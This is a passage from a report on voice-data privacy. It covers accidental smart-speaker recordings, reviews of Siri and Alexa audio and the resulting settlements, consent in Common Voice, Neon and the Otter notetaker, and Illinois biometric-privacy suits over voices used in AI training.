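The losses are greatest for depression. Of the 105 studies that Maran and colleagues reviewed, 76 used free speech, the type of recording for which Bridge2AI-Voice withholds spectrograms and transcripts. Without the audio, researchers also can't check a doubtful recording by ear, use the many speech models that take a waveform as input, or recompute the features with different settings. The last limitation is serious if the settings help explain the fall to 0.618. Altering the voices to hide the speakers isn't a good alternative, because it could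 erase the signs of disease.

Other medical projects set different limits on what they release. *Conversational speech for respiratory triage in primary care*, a pilot study, treats even its tables of derived features as protected health information and shows no spectrograms. *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment*, a European study, published feature values for 837 people who had agreed to further use of their data, but withheld the audio.

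On this evidence, spectrograms should be under the same access restrictions as the audio. They preserve enough of the voice to undermine much of the protection gained by withholding the recordings, while researchers still face much of the disadvantage of working without them. Summary measures, such as a recording's average pitch, disclose less about identity and could stay more widely available. Researchers could analyse the audio and spectrograms inside a secure computing system and take away only their results. CHoRUS, a sister project on critical illness, already works this way. However, repeatedly refining a model on commercial cloud computers can be very expensive, and a trained model may retain traces of the recordings.

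## How Alexa and Siri recordings were kept, reviewed and reused

People near a smart speaker often don't know that it is recording or who may hear the recording, unlike Bridge2AI-Voice volunteers, who sign a consent form and know when recording starts. Amazon, Apple and Google have all recorded people who weren't addressing their voice assistants. All three also paid reviewers to listen to some customer recordings to improve their speech software.

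### From the wake word to the training set

A smart speaker's microphone stays on all the time. Software on the device compares the sound with a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", and normally sends nothing to the company until it finds a match. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, took control of a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic to see how this works. Their findings, together with Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, show what would happen to the pharmacy request:

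1. A small model on the Echo scores the sound from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the wake word. If the score is above 0.57, the Echo turns on its light and starts sending audio.
2. A larger model on Amazon's servers checks for the wake word again. If it finds none, the server tells the Echo to stop.
3. The server transcribes the request and sends back a spoken answer.
4. Amazon stores the recording and the transcript under the customer's account.
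5. Reviewers check a small sample of requests for errors. In Amazon's example, a customer asks about the weather in Austin and Alexa takes it for Boston.
6. Amazon uses customers' requests, including reviewed ones, to train its models.

The threshold in the first step involves the same compromise as in speaker verification. On the Echo, it dropped to 0.43 during music playback or calls. The Echo sent no audio for near misses, defined as scores between 0.1 and the threshold. Xiaomi's speaker apparently did, without turning on its light.

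Amazon's server checks for the wake word a second time, but it can reject a false alarm only after the audio has arrived. Schönherr and colleagues found that a rejected activation still sent Amazon one to two seconds of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. When the server also accepted the false alarm, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more.

### How often speakers record by accident

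For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of Netflix shows to seven smart speakers from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. A camera filmed the speakers' lights while the team logged their network traffic. They excluded every moment when a character said the wake word, repeated most of the tests 12 times, and ran a second set of speakers in London.

Researchers who played television shows to smart speakers found no evidence of constant recording. Microsoft's Invoke and an Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" activated by accident most often, averaging 0.40 times an hour across all the shows. Apple's HomePod followed at 0.38. Google's Home Mini reached 0.95 an hour during *The West Wing*, which has very dense dialogue. Nearly every time a speaker lit up, it also sent audio to the company.

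An Echo Dot that activates by accident 0.40 times an hour would do so about 580 times a year beside a television that runs four hours a day. A tenth of the Echo Dot's accidental activations lasted at least eight seconds, so about 58 a year would be long enough to record a sentence or two about a relative's illness. An early version of the study led to headlines about speakers recording people up to 19 times a day, but the team replaced those figures after improving its analysis.

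Some accidental activations were easy to explain. Siri could mistake "I'm sorry" for "Hey Siri" because they sound similar, and "I care about" could activate Alexa. But most activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repetitions, so a household could not reliably prevent them by avoiding certain phrases. *Narcos*, with much of its dialogue in Spanish, caused the most activations per word. Dubois and colleagues suspect that people who speak English unclearly run a higher risk, although 12 television shows provide limited evidence for that.

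Schönherr and colleagues searched for phrases that smart speakers would mistake for their wake words. They used a pronouncing dictionary to count the speech sounds that differ between a phrase and the wake word, giving less weight to differences between easily confused sounds. A speech synthesiser then read the closest candidates aloud. The team found accidental triggers for all 11 speakers it tested, from eight manufacturers, and published more than 1,000. These results don't measure how often accidental triggers happen at home, because the team selected phrases for their similarity to the wake word.

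Both studies tested speakers that are now at least six years old, and newer detectors may be better. Newer assistants can also record by mistake in a way that neither study covers. When a customer joins Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on generative AI, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may then mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a new request.

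### Contractors listened to Siri recordings

Developers need people to listen to recordings because a speech recogniser can't identify errors in its own transcripts. Wake word detectors also can't identify their own errors, and their mistaken activations produce recordings that nobody meant to make. In 2019, Apple's reviewers had to mark whether each activation was deliberate or accidental, so their job included hearing private conversations.

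In July 2019 *The Guardian* reported that contractors reviewing Siri recordings regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. Apple suspended the programme, admitted that it had fallen short of its privacy ideals and apologised, as Bada (2026) recounts in *Après le scandale Siri, Apple glisse un micro au Genius Bar*. Apple then stopped keeping Siri audio by default but continued to keep computer-generated transcripts. Users could opt in to having samples of their audio reviewed, and Apple promised that only its own employees would hear them.

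Apple later agreed to pay $95 million to settle a US class action, and the deal became public in January 2025. Owners could claim up to $20 for each device on which Siri had activated by accident during a private conversation. Apple denied wrongdoing, and because the case settled, no court decided whether the recordings broke the law.

Thomas Le Bonniec listened to thousands of Siri recordings in Ireland in 2019 while working for Globe Technical Services, an Apple subcontractor. He says the recordings could reveal intimate moments and identify the speakers, according to a Politico report quoted by Tsai in *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*. On 13 February 2025 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, used his account in a complaint to the Paris prosecutor. According to *Plainte de la LDH auprès du parquet de Paris contre Apple*, a written question to the government from the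 member of parliament Philippe Latombe, the complaint targets Apple but is formally against persons unknown, and its grounds include invasion of privacy and unlawful data processing.

In October 2025 the prosecutor's office said it had referred the investigation to France's cybercrime office, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025). It had announced no charges at that point. In response, Apple pointed to a January 2025 blog post in which it said it keeps no Siri audio unless the user opts in. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reports that Apple keeps some opted-in samples for up to two years and that outside contractors may review them. If that is right, Apple has moved away from its 2019 promise to use only employees for review.

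### Google's settlement paid buyers more than people it recorded

Google faced a similar lawsuit from July 2019. The plaintiffs alleged that Google Assistant recorded people when nobody had said "Hey Google", and that Google used those recordings to improve its speech recognition and passed some to outside reviewers. Google denied the allegations but agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million to settle. A federal judge gave final approval on 13 October, but claimants could receive nothing until she entered the judgment (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*).

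About 1.49 million people filed claims. After roughly $22.7 million in lawyers' fees and $1 million in costs, about $30 per claim remains, before the cost of running the settlement. People recorded by accident will get much less than that. Under the *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, buyers receive four points for each Google device, up to three devices, while people whose conversations Google recorded or shared receive one point each. Rijo expects payments of about $18 to $56 for buyers and $2 to $10 for people who were recorded.

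The difference reflects how strong each group's position was in court. In 2022 the judge let buyers sue as a class for breach of contract, but refused to certify classes of people who were recorded by accident or whose recordings reviewers had heard. The settlement covers only Google Assistant users and members of their households. A visitor whom Google recorded at a friend's home therefore has no claim under it, although she had even less chance to agree to the recording.

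### Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely

In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and the Justice Department accused Amazon of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The law requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13, to delete the data when a parent asks, and to keep it only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which they collected it.

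More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, with their names, birth dates and sex, according to the FTC. By default, Amazon kept the children's recordings and transcripts forever, linked to these profiles. When parents asked Amazon to delete recordings, it removed the audio but kept transcripts in other databases, where it could still use them to develop products. Amazon handled adults' deletion requests the same way. For at least a year, 30,000 employees had access to Alexa users' recordings, many of whom did not need it.

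Amazon disagreed with the claims. It said that keeping the recordings let parents see how their children used Alexa and helped the company provide and improve the service. The FTC rejected improving speech recognition as a reason to keep children's voice recordings, and one of its commissioners, Alvaro Bedoya, wrote that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law", as quoted in EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* (2023).

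The recordings were valuable because speech recognisers trained mostly on adults make more mistakes with children, and the need for parental consent makes recordings of children scarce. Children have shorter vocal tracts, so the energy of each vowel lies in higher frequency bands than in adult speech. They also pronounce words less consistently, and their speech changes from year to year. Amazon could fairly argue that children benefit from an assistant that understands them, but it could have collected speech from families who had agreed to it, deleted the recordings on a schedule, and not kept transcripts that parents had asked it to delete.

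Amazon paid a $25 million penalty, about $31 per child profile. The court order also bars it from using voice recordings covered by a deletion request to create or improve any data product. It must delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*.

The ban on reuse depends on a parent making a request, and it covers only future use. The published terms don't require Amazon to withdraw models already trained on the recordings. Amazon still tells customers that it may keep using systems trained on their data after deleting the data. Removing a recording's influence from a trained model is a separate technical problem.

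### The 2025 changes to the children's rule

The FTC amended its COPPA Rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Four of them matter for speech:

- A company must have a written policy that states why it keeps children's data, what business need this serves and when it will delete the data. It may not keep the data indefinitely.
- Voiceprints now count as personal information.
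- A company needs separate consent from a parent before it passes a child's data to other companies, unless the service depends on it. The FTC explained that training AI does not count as such a need.
- A company may process a child's spoken request without a parent's prior consent if it uses the audio only to respond and deletes it immediately afterwards. This had previously been FTC enforcement policy.

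In its *Children's Privacy Disclosure*, Amazon says that without a parent's permission it may process a child's voice for some Alexa features but won't store it.

The separate consent for AI training applies when data goes to another company. If a company trains its own assistant on recordings it collected with a parent's general consent, the main limit is the ban on keeping them indefinitely. That ban leaves some room for argument, because a company that retrains its models every few months could always say it still needs last year's recordings.

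### What the companies keep now

In 2019 Amazon told a US senator that it kept Alexa recordings and transcripts until the customer deleted them, according to TechRadar's *Amazon Alexa stores voice recordings for as long as it likes*. Customers can now set a time limit. In the table, the Apple entry is based on the company's 2025 statements, the Google entry on the rules it introduced in 2020, and the entry for Meta's smart glasses on its April 2025 privacy notice.

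| Product | Keeps audio by default? | How long | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Yes | Until deleted, or 3 or 18 months if the customer chooses | Can refuse storage and limit use for improving services |
| Siri | No | Up to two years for some opted-in samples | Review only after opting in |
| Google Assistant | No | Until deleted, or a set period such as 3 or 18 months | Audio saved only after opting in |
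| Meta's smart glasses | Yes | Up to a year, or 90 days for accidental recordings Meta detects | Can delete recordings but not refuse storage while using voice commands |

Smart glasses make accidental recording harder to avoid because people wear them in shops, on trains and in other people's homes. The wearer can review and delete what was stored, but a stranger whose voice is in the background can't, and probably doesn't know the recordings exist.

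The strictest Alexa setting, "Don't save recordings", deletes the audio once Alexa has answered. Amazon still keeps the transcript until the conversation has been inactive for 30 days, according to its *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*. The setting also deletes the customer's Voice ID, a stored model of the voice that lets Alexa recognise who is speaking, so customers who want Voice ID have to let Amazon keep recordings. Voice ID has led to a lawsuit in Illinois.

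After a customer deletes a conversation, Amazon may still keep reminders, orders and remembered preferences from it, along with copies of the data that it no longer links to the customer. If a customer had made a pharmacy request, for example, Amazon could delete the recording and transcript but keep a six o'clock reminder about Dad's heart tablets. She asked for that reminder, but it also contains the most sensitive part of what she said.

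Apple is testing a similar separation of audio and text in its shops. According to Bada, a pilot called Live Notes transcribes and summarises conversations between customers and repair staff if both agree. Apple says it discards the audio and keeps the text, which the technician can correct first.

### Processing speech on the device

Until March 2025, some Echo owners could keep almost all their voice recordings out of Amazon's cloud by turning on a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the Echo transcribe requests itself and send Amazon the text. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports that the option was available only to US customers using a fourth-generation Echo Dot, Echo Show 10 or Echo Show 15 in English.

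Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025 and moved the people who used it to "Don't save recordings". In an email quoted in Gizmodo's *Amazon Will Listen to All Your Voice Recordings If You Use Alexa*, the company said its new generative AI features needed its cloud's processing power. Only about 0.03% of Echo users had the setting on, according to The Independent. That is weak evidence that customers didn't want it, because most Echos couldn't use the setting and it was off by default on those that could.

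Local transcription would keep the sound of the voice and the room from Amazon, so a reviewer could not hear a couple arguing. An accidental activation would still send the words, which may be the most sensitive part of a conversation about a medical appointment. Even with the setting on, the device still sent out some audio, such as calls, voice messages and the recordings used to create a Voice ID, according to an Amazon notice quoted by Tsai in *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature*.

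The names of such features can be misleading. Amazon still offers Local Voice Control, which lets an Echo switch on a lamp without an internet connection, but the Echo sends the recording to the cloud once the connection returns.

The main drawback of on-device processing is the hardware it needs. The wake word model that Schönherr and colleagues examined was under two megabytes but still used about half of the Echo's processor time. The smallest version of Whisper, which can transcribe ordinary speech but makes many more mistakes than the large ones, has 39 million parameters and needs about 78 megabytes at two bytes each. A language model of 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs 1.5 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. Tom's Guide's *Amazon is removing this privacy feature from its Echo smart speakers* points out that recent iPhones and Pixels have much more powerful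 chips than an Echo Dot, which costs hundreds of dollars less. People who can afford more powerful devices therefore get better privacy.

Developers also lose training data. Amazon argues that it needs real requests from many kinds of customers to handle their accents, dialects and noisy rooms. Without them, people whom speech recognition already serves badly might wait longest for improvements. One alternative is federated learning, in which each device trains on its owner's speech and sends the company only the resulting changes to the model. But the 2023 study of shared gradients discussed earlier found that an attacker could use these changes to recover speech and information about the speaker.

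Companies can also run larger models on servers designed to delete the data after processing each request. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, works this way, and Apple lets outside researchers inspect the server software. A cheap device can then use a large model without leaving a recording behind, but users must trust the company more than they would if the audio never left their phone.

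Assistants now also collect much more than speech. Hue's *Siri AI, iOS 27, Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Apple announced a new Siri that draws on Google's Gemini models. According to 24matins' *Siri devient plus puissant… et plus intrusif* (2026), it can search more widely through the contents of a user's apps, although the user can restrict this in the settings. A ten-second recording may reveal less than the messages and calendar entries the assistant reads to answer it. Someone who wants to keep a father's illness private would have to check the app permissions as well as the microphone settings.

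## Consent in Common Voice, Neon and Otter

People who buy a smart speaker agree to have their commands answered, but companies have reused the recordings for other purposes. Some collectors of speech ask for permission to train on it. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, runs Common Voice, which asks volunteers to donate recordings. In 2025, the phone app Neon paid users for recordings of their calls. Otter, a meeting transcription service, gets permission from the customer who brings it into the meeting. The three differ in who gives permission, what use it allows, whether it covers other people on the recording, and whether anyone can withdraw it.

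### Common Voice asks volunteers to read aloud

Volunteers on the Common Voice website read aloud sentences that other people have donated. Other volunteers then check that the speaker read each sentence correctly, as Mozilla explains on the site. Mozilla publishes a new release of the dataset every three months. Volunteers can choose whether to add details about themselves, such as their accent, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Why Metadata Matters*. These details help Mozilla find out whose speech is missing.

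In March 2024, version 17 of Common Voice contained 31,175 hours of recordings in 124 languages, of which listeners had validated 20,408 hours. The collection is unusually strong in languages that companies neglect. For example, the Pashto recordings in version 25.0 take up 98 gigabytes and the English ones 88, according to Mozilla Data Collective, the platform that now distributes them.

Reading donated sentences aloud protects volunteers in one respect, because the words do not reveal personal details such as a father's heart condition. Mozilla now also publishes spontaneous speech, in which people answer questions in their own words. One of these datasets is in Serian Bidayuh, a language of Malaysian Borneo. In a small community, a neighbour may be able to recognise a speaker from her approximate age and what she said about last weekend.

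### Volunteers agree to almost any use

Mozilla publishes these recordings under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that places a work in the public domain. Anyone may copy them, sell them or train a commercial model on them without paying or crediting the speakers. CC0 gives up more rights than the CC BY licence on VoxCeleb. The person who applies CC0 also waives publicity and privacy rights in their "image or likeness", as far as the law allows. Whether a voice counts as a likeness is debatable, and a licence can't cancel rights under the GDPR.

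Common Voice volunteers know that they are helping to build voice technology, unlike most speakers in a web corpus. But a volunteer who wants speech recognition to work in Pashto has also agreed to let others use her voice to train a cloning model, whether or not she thought of that.

The main limit is in Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service*, which prohibit any attempt to trace, match or re-identify a contributor. The person who downloads the files agrees to these terms, but someone who gets a copy from a colleague has not. Mozilla also can't see when someone matches the clips against named voices, because that happens on a private computer.

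For years, people could download Common Voice recordings after giving an email address, and Mozilla also kept copies on Hugging Face. Since October 2025, Mozilla has released the dataset only through Mozilla Data Collective, where developers must create an account and accept the terms. The platform also lets communities sell their datasets and set their own conditions, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025). In its first announcement of the platform, Mozilla wrote that contributors had long asked for licences other than CC0. A language community could now let universities use its recordings for free and charge companies. The organisation that uploads the dataset sets these conditions, and individual speakers may disagree with its choices.

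### Withdrawal works only for future releases

Common Voice volunteers can ask Mozilla to remove their recordings. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Mozilla Common Voice Dataset*, Mozilla keeps a list of downloaders to help it act on these requests and tries to reduce copying of the dataset elsewhere. Article 17(2) of the GDPR similarly requires an organisation that must erase data it has published to take reasonable steps to inform others who are using it. Mozilla may struggle to identify the recordings of volunteers who contributed without an account.

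Each Common Voice release is a snapshot of the dataset. Mozilla's *Common Voice v24.0 Dataset Release Timeline* (2025) gives a cut-off of 5 December 2025 for version 24 and a target publication date of 17 December. A volunteer who withdrew in January 2026 could have been left out of the next version, but anyone who had already downloaded version 24 would still have her clips.

Mozilla can only ask these people to delete their copies. Suppose 2,000 people downloaded a release and 95% of them complied. That would leave 100 copies, and any of them could be the source of more. Researchers also keep old versions so that they can compare systems on the same data. Mozilla once removed self-service access to the old versions, then restored it because handling requests by email worked poorly, as it explained in *Need an old version of the dataset?*

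Models also outlast the recordings. The Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice 17.0* page on Hugging Face no longer has the recordings, but it still links to models trained on them and to 14 apps that use the dataset.

### Neon paid callers by the minute

Neon rose from 476th to second place among social networking apps in Apple's US store within a week in September 2025, according to Dexerto's *Top social media app lets you sell your phone calls*. It paid 30 cents a minute for calls between two Neon users. For other calls it paid 15 cents a minute, up to $30 a day, according to heise online's *For AI training*. At the lower rate, a user earned $9 an hour, more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, and reached the daily limit after 200 minutes of calls.

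Neon's terms allowed it to sell the data to AI companies for "developing, training, testing, and improving" their models, as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025). It recorded incoming and outgoing calls but saved only the user's side unless both people had the app. The company also said it removed personal data before selling the recordings.

Saving only the user's side of a conversation keeps the other person's voice out of the training data, but not necessarily the private information that person shares. If the user asks, "So Dad's biopsy is on Tuesday?", the saved audio includes the father's medical information.

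Neon was barely a week old when TechCrunch reporters found that any logged-in user could access other people's recordings, transcripts and phone numbers, and the numbers they had called (summarized in Engadget's *Call-recording app Neon goes offline after security flaw uncovered*). By watching the traffic between the app and Neon's servers, they saw that the servers did not check whether users had a right to the files they requested. CyberInsider's *Call recording app Neon exposed all user communications in major leak* reports that call times, durations and earnings were exposed in the same way. Neon had promised to remove personal data from the copies it sold, but the originals on its servers were still linked to phone numbers, including those of people who had never installed the app.

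Neon's founder, Alex Kiam, shut down the servers and told users about the pause, but didn't mention the flaw at first. He later apologised by email and said the app would return "soon" with more security, as Engadget's *Viral app Neon vows to return* reports. In the meantime, users couldn't cash out.

### Payment improves consent only for the person paid

Paying speakers for their recordings makes the exchange hard to misunderstand. Neon's users knew that someone would pay for their calls, whereas many voice assistant customers never learn that reviewers may hear their requests. Payment also gives speakers a share of the money that companies make from their speech.

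Paying $9 an hour for phone calls may draw the most recordings from the poorest speakers. That alone doesn't invalidate their consent, any more than a low wage invalidates a job contract. The effect on other people is more serious, because paying by the minute gave Neon's users a reason to record as much talk as possible. According to 9to5Mac, TechCrunch found signs that some were secretly recording face-to-face conversations to earn more. Someone who did this for 20 minutes would earn $3, and in California could owe the other person $5,000 in damages.

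People who are paid for their recordings may also not know how they will be used. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors with 4 to 20 years of experience for *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*. Many found it hard to tell whether an anonymous client on a job platform wanted an actor or was collecting speech to train a synthesiser. One actor's agent asked a television client to confirm that it would not use the recordings for AI. The client refused, and the actor and agent turned the job down. Few of the actors interviewed had an agent or lawyer who could ask such questions.

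Auditions worried the actors most, because actors send in a sample before any contract exists. Non-disclosure agreements protect many clients, but the actors have no equivalent protection. They treat a request for an unusually long sample as a warning sign, which helps against someone who wants hours of training data. However, a normal one-minute audition is already more than enough to clone a voice.

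Sharma and colleagues also point out that a single payment is a poor match for a model that may earn money for years. Twenty interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they do show that people who sell their voices for a living often can't find out what they are agreeing to. A casual seller on a phone app is unlikely to do better.

### Otter trained on people who had no account

Otter Notetaker joins a Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams meeting as an extra participant and sends the audio to Otter's servers, which return a transcript. On 24 February 2025 it joined a Zoom meeting attended by Justin Brewer, a Californian who had never had an Otter account. That August he filed a proposed class action, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), on behalf of people like him.

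Brewer's main evidence is Otter's own privacy policy, in which the company wrote, "We train our proprietary artificial intelligence on de-identified audio recordings." Otter also trained on transcripts, which it acknowledged might contain personal information. It did not explain how it de-identified the audio, and deleting names would not be enough.

He alleges that consent failed at several points:

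- Otter asked the host for permission to join only if the host was not an Otter customer. If the host had linked an Otter account to the meeting software, the notetaker could join without asking anyone.
- A setting that notified participants before the meeting was off by default.
- Only the host could turn the notetaker off during the meeting.
- Otter told its customers to make sure they had the necessary permissions from co-workers, friends and others.

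The last point made customers responsible for asking for consent, though most had probably never read the policy. Even a customer who had read it could only tell colleagues that Otter trained on their speech, because the policy gave colleagues no way to refuse the training and stay in the meeting.

The court combined Brewer's suit with similar ones in October 2025. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs add the allegation in their joint complaint that Otter makes voiceprints to recognise speakers from one meeting to the next.

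Otter responds that it only provides a service at its customer's direction, so it can't be an outsider listening in. It also argues that the plaintiffs have shown no injury. In an April 2026 brief, it wrote that they do not plausibly claim to have disclosed "private or sensitive information (or any information whatsoever)", as quoted in MLex's *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims* (2026).

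### One-party and all-party consent

US wiretap laws were written with telephones in mind, and they differ on how many people must agree to a recording. Federal law and most states require the consent of only one participant, who can be the person recording. California, Florida, Illinois and Massachusetts are among the states that require everyone's consent, according to Goodwin's *AI Transcription Tools Under Scrutiny*. If three of the four people in a meeting agree, the recording is lawful under the one-person rule but unlawful where everyone must consent. Recording from another state doesn't always avoid the stricter rule. In 2006, California's Supreme Court applied it to a company that recorded calls with Californians from an office in Georgia.

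Even where one person's consent is enough, it does not protect a recording made to commit a crime or a tort, a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* explains that the Otter plaintiffs rely on this exception. The intended wrong usually has to be separate from the recording itself, or the exception would leave little of the one-party consent rule. Training a model or building voiceprints without permission might qualify, but Otter can reply that it was trying to improve a product, which is an ordinary business aim.

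California law also treats a recording device differently from a third person who listens in. A participant who secretly tapes a conversation breaks the rule on recording but isn't eavesdropping. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court held that a man could sue a lawyer who had listened to his call on an extension phone, even though the other person on the call had asked the lawyer to listen. The dispute over AI notetakers is largely about whether they are more like a participant's tape recorder or a third person listening in.

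Some judges decide whether a company is an eavesdropper by asking whether it is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) warns that permission to train on customers' calls may be enough to meet that test. It discusses *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, in which a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the claim of a customer who had given her name, address and card details to a voice agent that takes restaurant orders.

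### The Otter ruling of August 2026

On 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee allowed the central claims against Otter to continue under federal wiretap law, California's privacy act and BIPA, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed the claims that Otter had hacked the participants' computers, along with several narrower privacy claims, and let the plaintiffs amend them.

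The judge found it plausible that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes and was therefore an eavesdropper, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). Some summaries, such as Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), overstate the ruling by saying the court held that Otter was an eavesdropper. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so nobody has yet proved anything about Otter's training. If the case continues to the exchange of evidence, the plaintiffs could demand records of which meetings Otter used.

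The judge required detail about what the plaintiffs had discussed. O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* reports that claims for invasion of privacy survived only for a person who described a call with a medical provider, and that calling a conversation "sensitive" was not enough. The requirement filters out weak claims, but people may have to reveal part of a private conversation to sue over its recording.

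### Other suits in 2026

Most of the newer cases concern people who never chose to use the product. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes the first three cases in the table, and Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* covers the fourth.

| Defendant | What the plaintiffs allege | Stage |
|---|---|---|
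| SoundHound | Its voice agent answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant and kept the conversation to improve its models. The caller heard only that the call "will be recorded" | Filed in California state court |
| Granola | Its notetaker takes sound directly from the user's computer, so no extra participant appears in the meeting | Filed in federal court in July |
| Google | It turned on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default | Dismissed in July, then amended |
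| Meta | It stores private videos from its smart glasses to train AI models | Bystanders added to the suit |

Judges have not settled on one approach. Holland & Knight (2026) report that one court let a claim against Invoca, which analyses business calls, continue in November 2025, while another dismissed a federal wiretap claim against the dental company Heartland Dental two months later. The Google plaintiffs lost the first round because, as the lawyer Vivian Wen explains, they described what Gemini could have read without identifying any personal data that it did read. A company's capability may therefore help show that it is an eavesdropper, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed. People outside the company can rarely find out whether it trained on their speech, so the requirement to show harm favours companies that disclose little.

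### Four tests for consent

The table applies the four questions to each arrangement, with professional voice acting added.

| | Who gives consent? | For which use? | Does it cover others on the recording? | Can it be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | The speaker | Almost any | Seldom an issue, as people read alone | Only for future releases |
| Neon | The paid user | Training and testing AI, by any buyer | Leaves out the other voice unless both use Neon, but not talk about other people | Not for copies already sold |
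| Otter | The customer, sometimes the host | Transcripts and training | No, according to the plaintiffs | Non-customers have no account to manage |
| Voice acting | The actor | Often unclear | Seldom an issue | Little control after delivery |

A notetaker can transcribe a meeting without training on it, so the easiest improvement would be to ask about training separately and treat silence as a refusal. On some plans, Granola does the reverse and trains unless the customer opts out. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* points out that opting out does nothing about models already trained.

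Getting consent from the other people in a meeting is harder, though better design can solve part of the problem. Read.ai, a competitor of Otter, lets any participant stop the recording, as Brewer notes in his complaint. A junior employee may still hesitate to do so in front of her manager. A company could instead train only on the speech of people who had agreed. That is fairly easy when everyone joins from a separate computer and the meeting software can tell the microphones apart. When several people share one microphone, the company would need voiceprints to recognise those who had agreed, and Illinois requires a separate written release for voiceprints.

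Effective withdrawal would make Common Voice less open and therefore less useful. If Mozilla kept the recordings on its own servers and had developers train there, deleting a clip would remove it for every later project. But this would be harder to use than a download for developers who lack money or a good connection, many of whom work on the languages Common Voice exists to support.

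## The Illinois lawsuits over voices in training data

Neon's users and Otter's customers chose to use a product, but Carol Marin, who reported the news in Chicago for five decades, says AI companies trained models on her voice without asking her. Between 11 and 13 May 2026, Marin and other Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine class actions in Chicago's federal court against Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung, according to *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026).

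The suits rest mainly on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Most BIPA cases so far have been about fingerprint time clocks. The question in these suits is whether a company that trains a model on someone's speech has collected that person's voiceprint.

### What BIPA requires

BIPA covers a short list of biometric identifiers that includes voiceprints, fingerprints and scans of the face. A private company that handles them must follow five rules:

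- It must publish a policy that states how long it keeps the data and when it destroys them.
- Before collecting the data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release.
- It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from them.
- It may not disclose them without consent, with a few exceptions.
- It must protect them with reasonable care.

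People can sue under BIPA themselves, and since a 2019 ruling by the Illinois Supreme Court they don't have to show that a violation harmed them. A company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual loss if that is greater.

In 2023 the same court held that every scan was a separate violation. An employee who clocked in and out by fingerprint on 250 days could have claimed for 500 violations, or $500,000 at the lower rate. In August 2024 the legislature changed the law so that repeatedly collecting the same identifier from the same person by the same method counts as one violation. Lindsey Dorcus, one of the plaintiffs, has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. If each book had counted as a separate violation, she could have claimed at least $200,000 from each company.

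The plaintiffs instead seek damages under each of the five rules, which could bring each person up to $25,000. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) against Google, filed by the Chicago law firm representing them, puts the class at hundreds of thousands of people or more. With 200,000 members, total damages would range from $200 million for one negligent violation per person to $5 billion for five reckless violations per person. Sums like these give a company a strong reason to settle even if it expects to win.

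### Google's earlier settlements

To get the higher rate, the plaintiffs must show that Google acted at least recklessly. They point to its earlier settlements of about $100 million over face grouping in Google Photos, $8.75 million over voice and face models of Illinois schoolchildren, and $1.375 billion with the state of Texas.

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced the settlement on 9 May 2025, although Loevy & Loevy dates the payment to November 2025. The settlement also resolved claims about location tracking and private browsing, so only part of the money was for claims about voices and faces. Texas has its own biometric law, which explicitly covers voiceprints but lets only the attorney general sue. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion under that law in 2024, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026).

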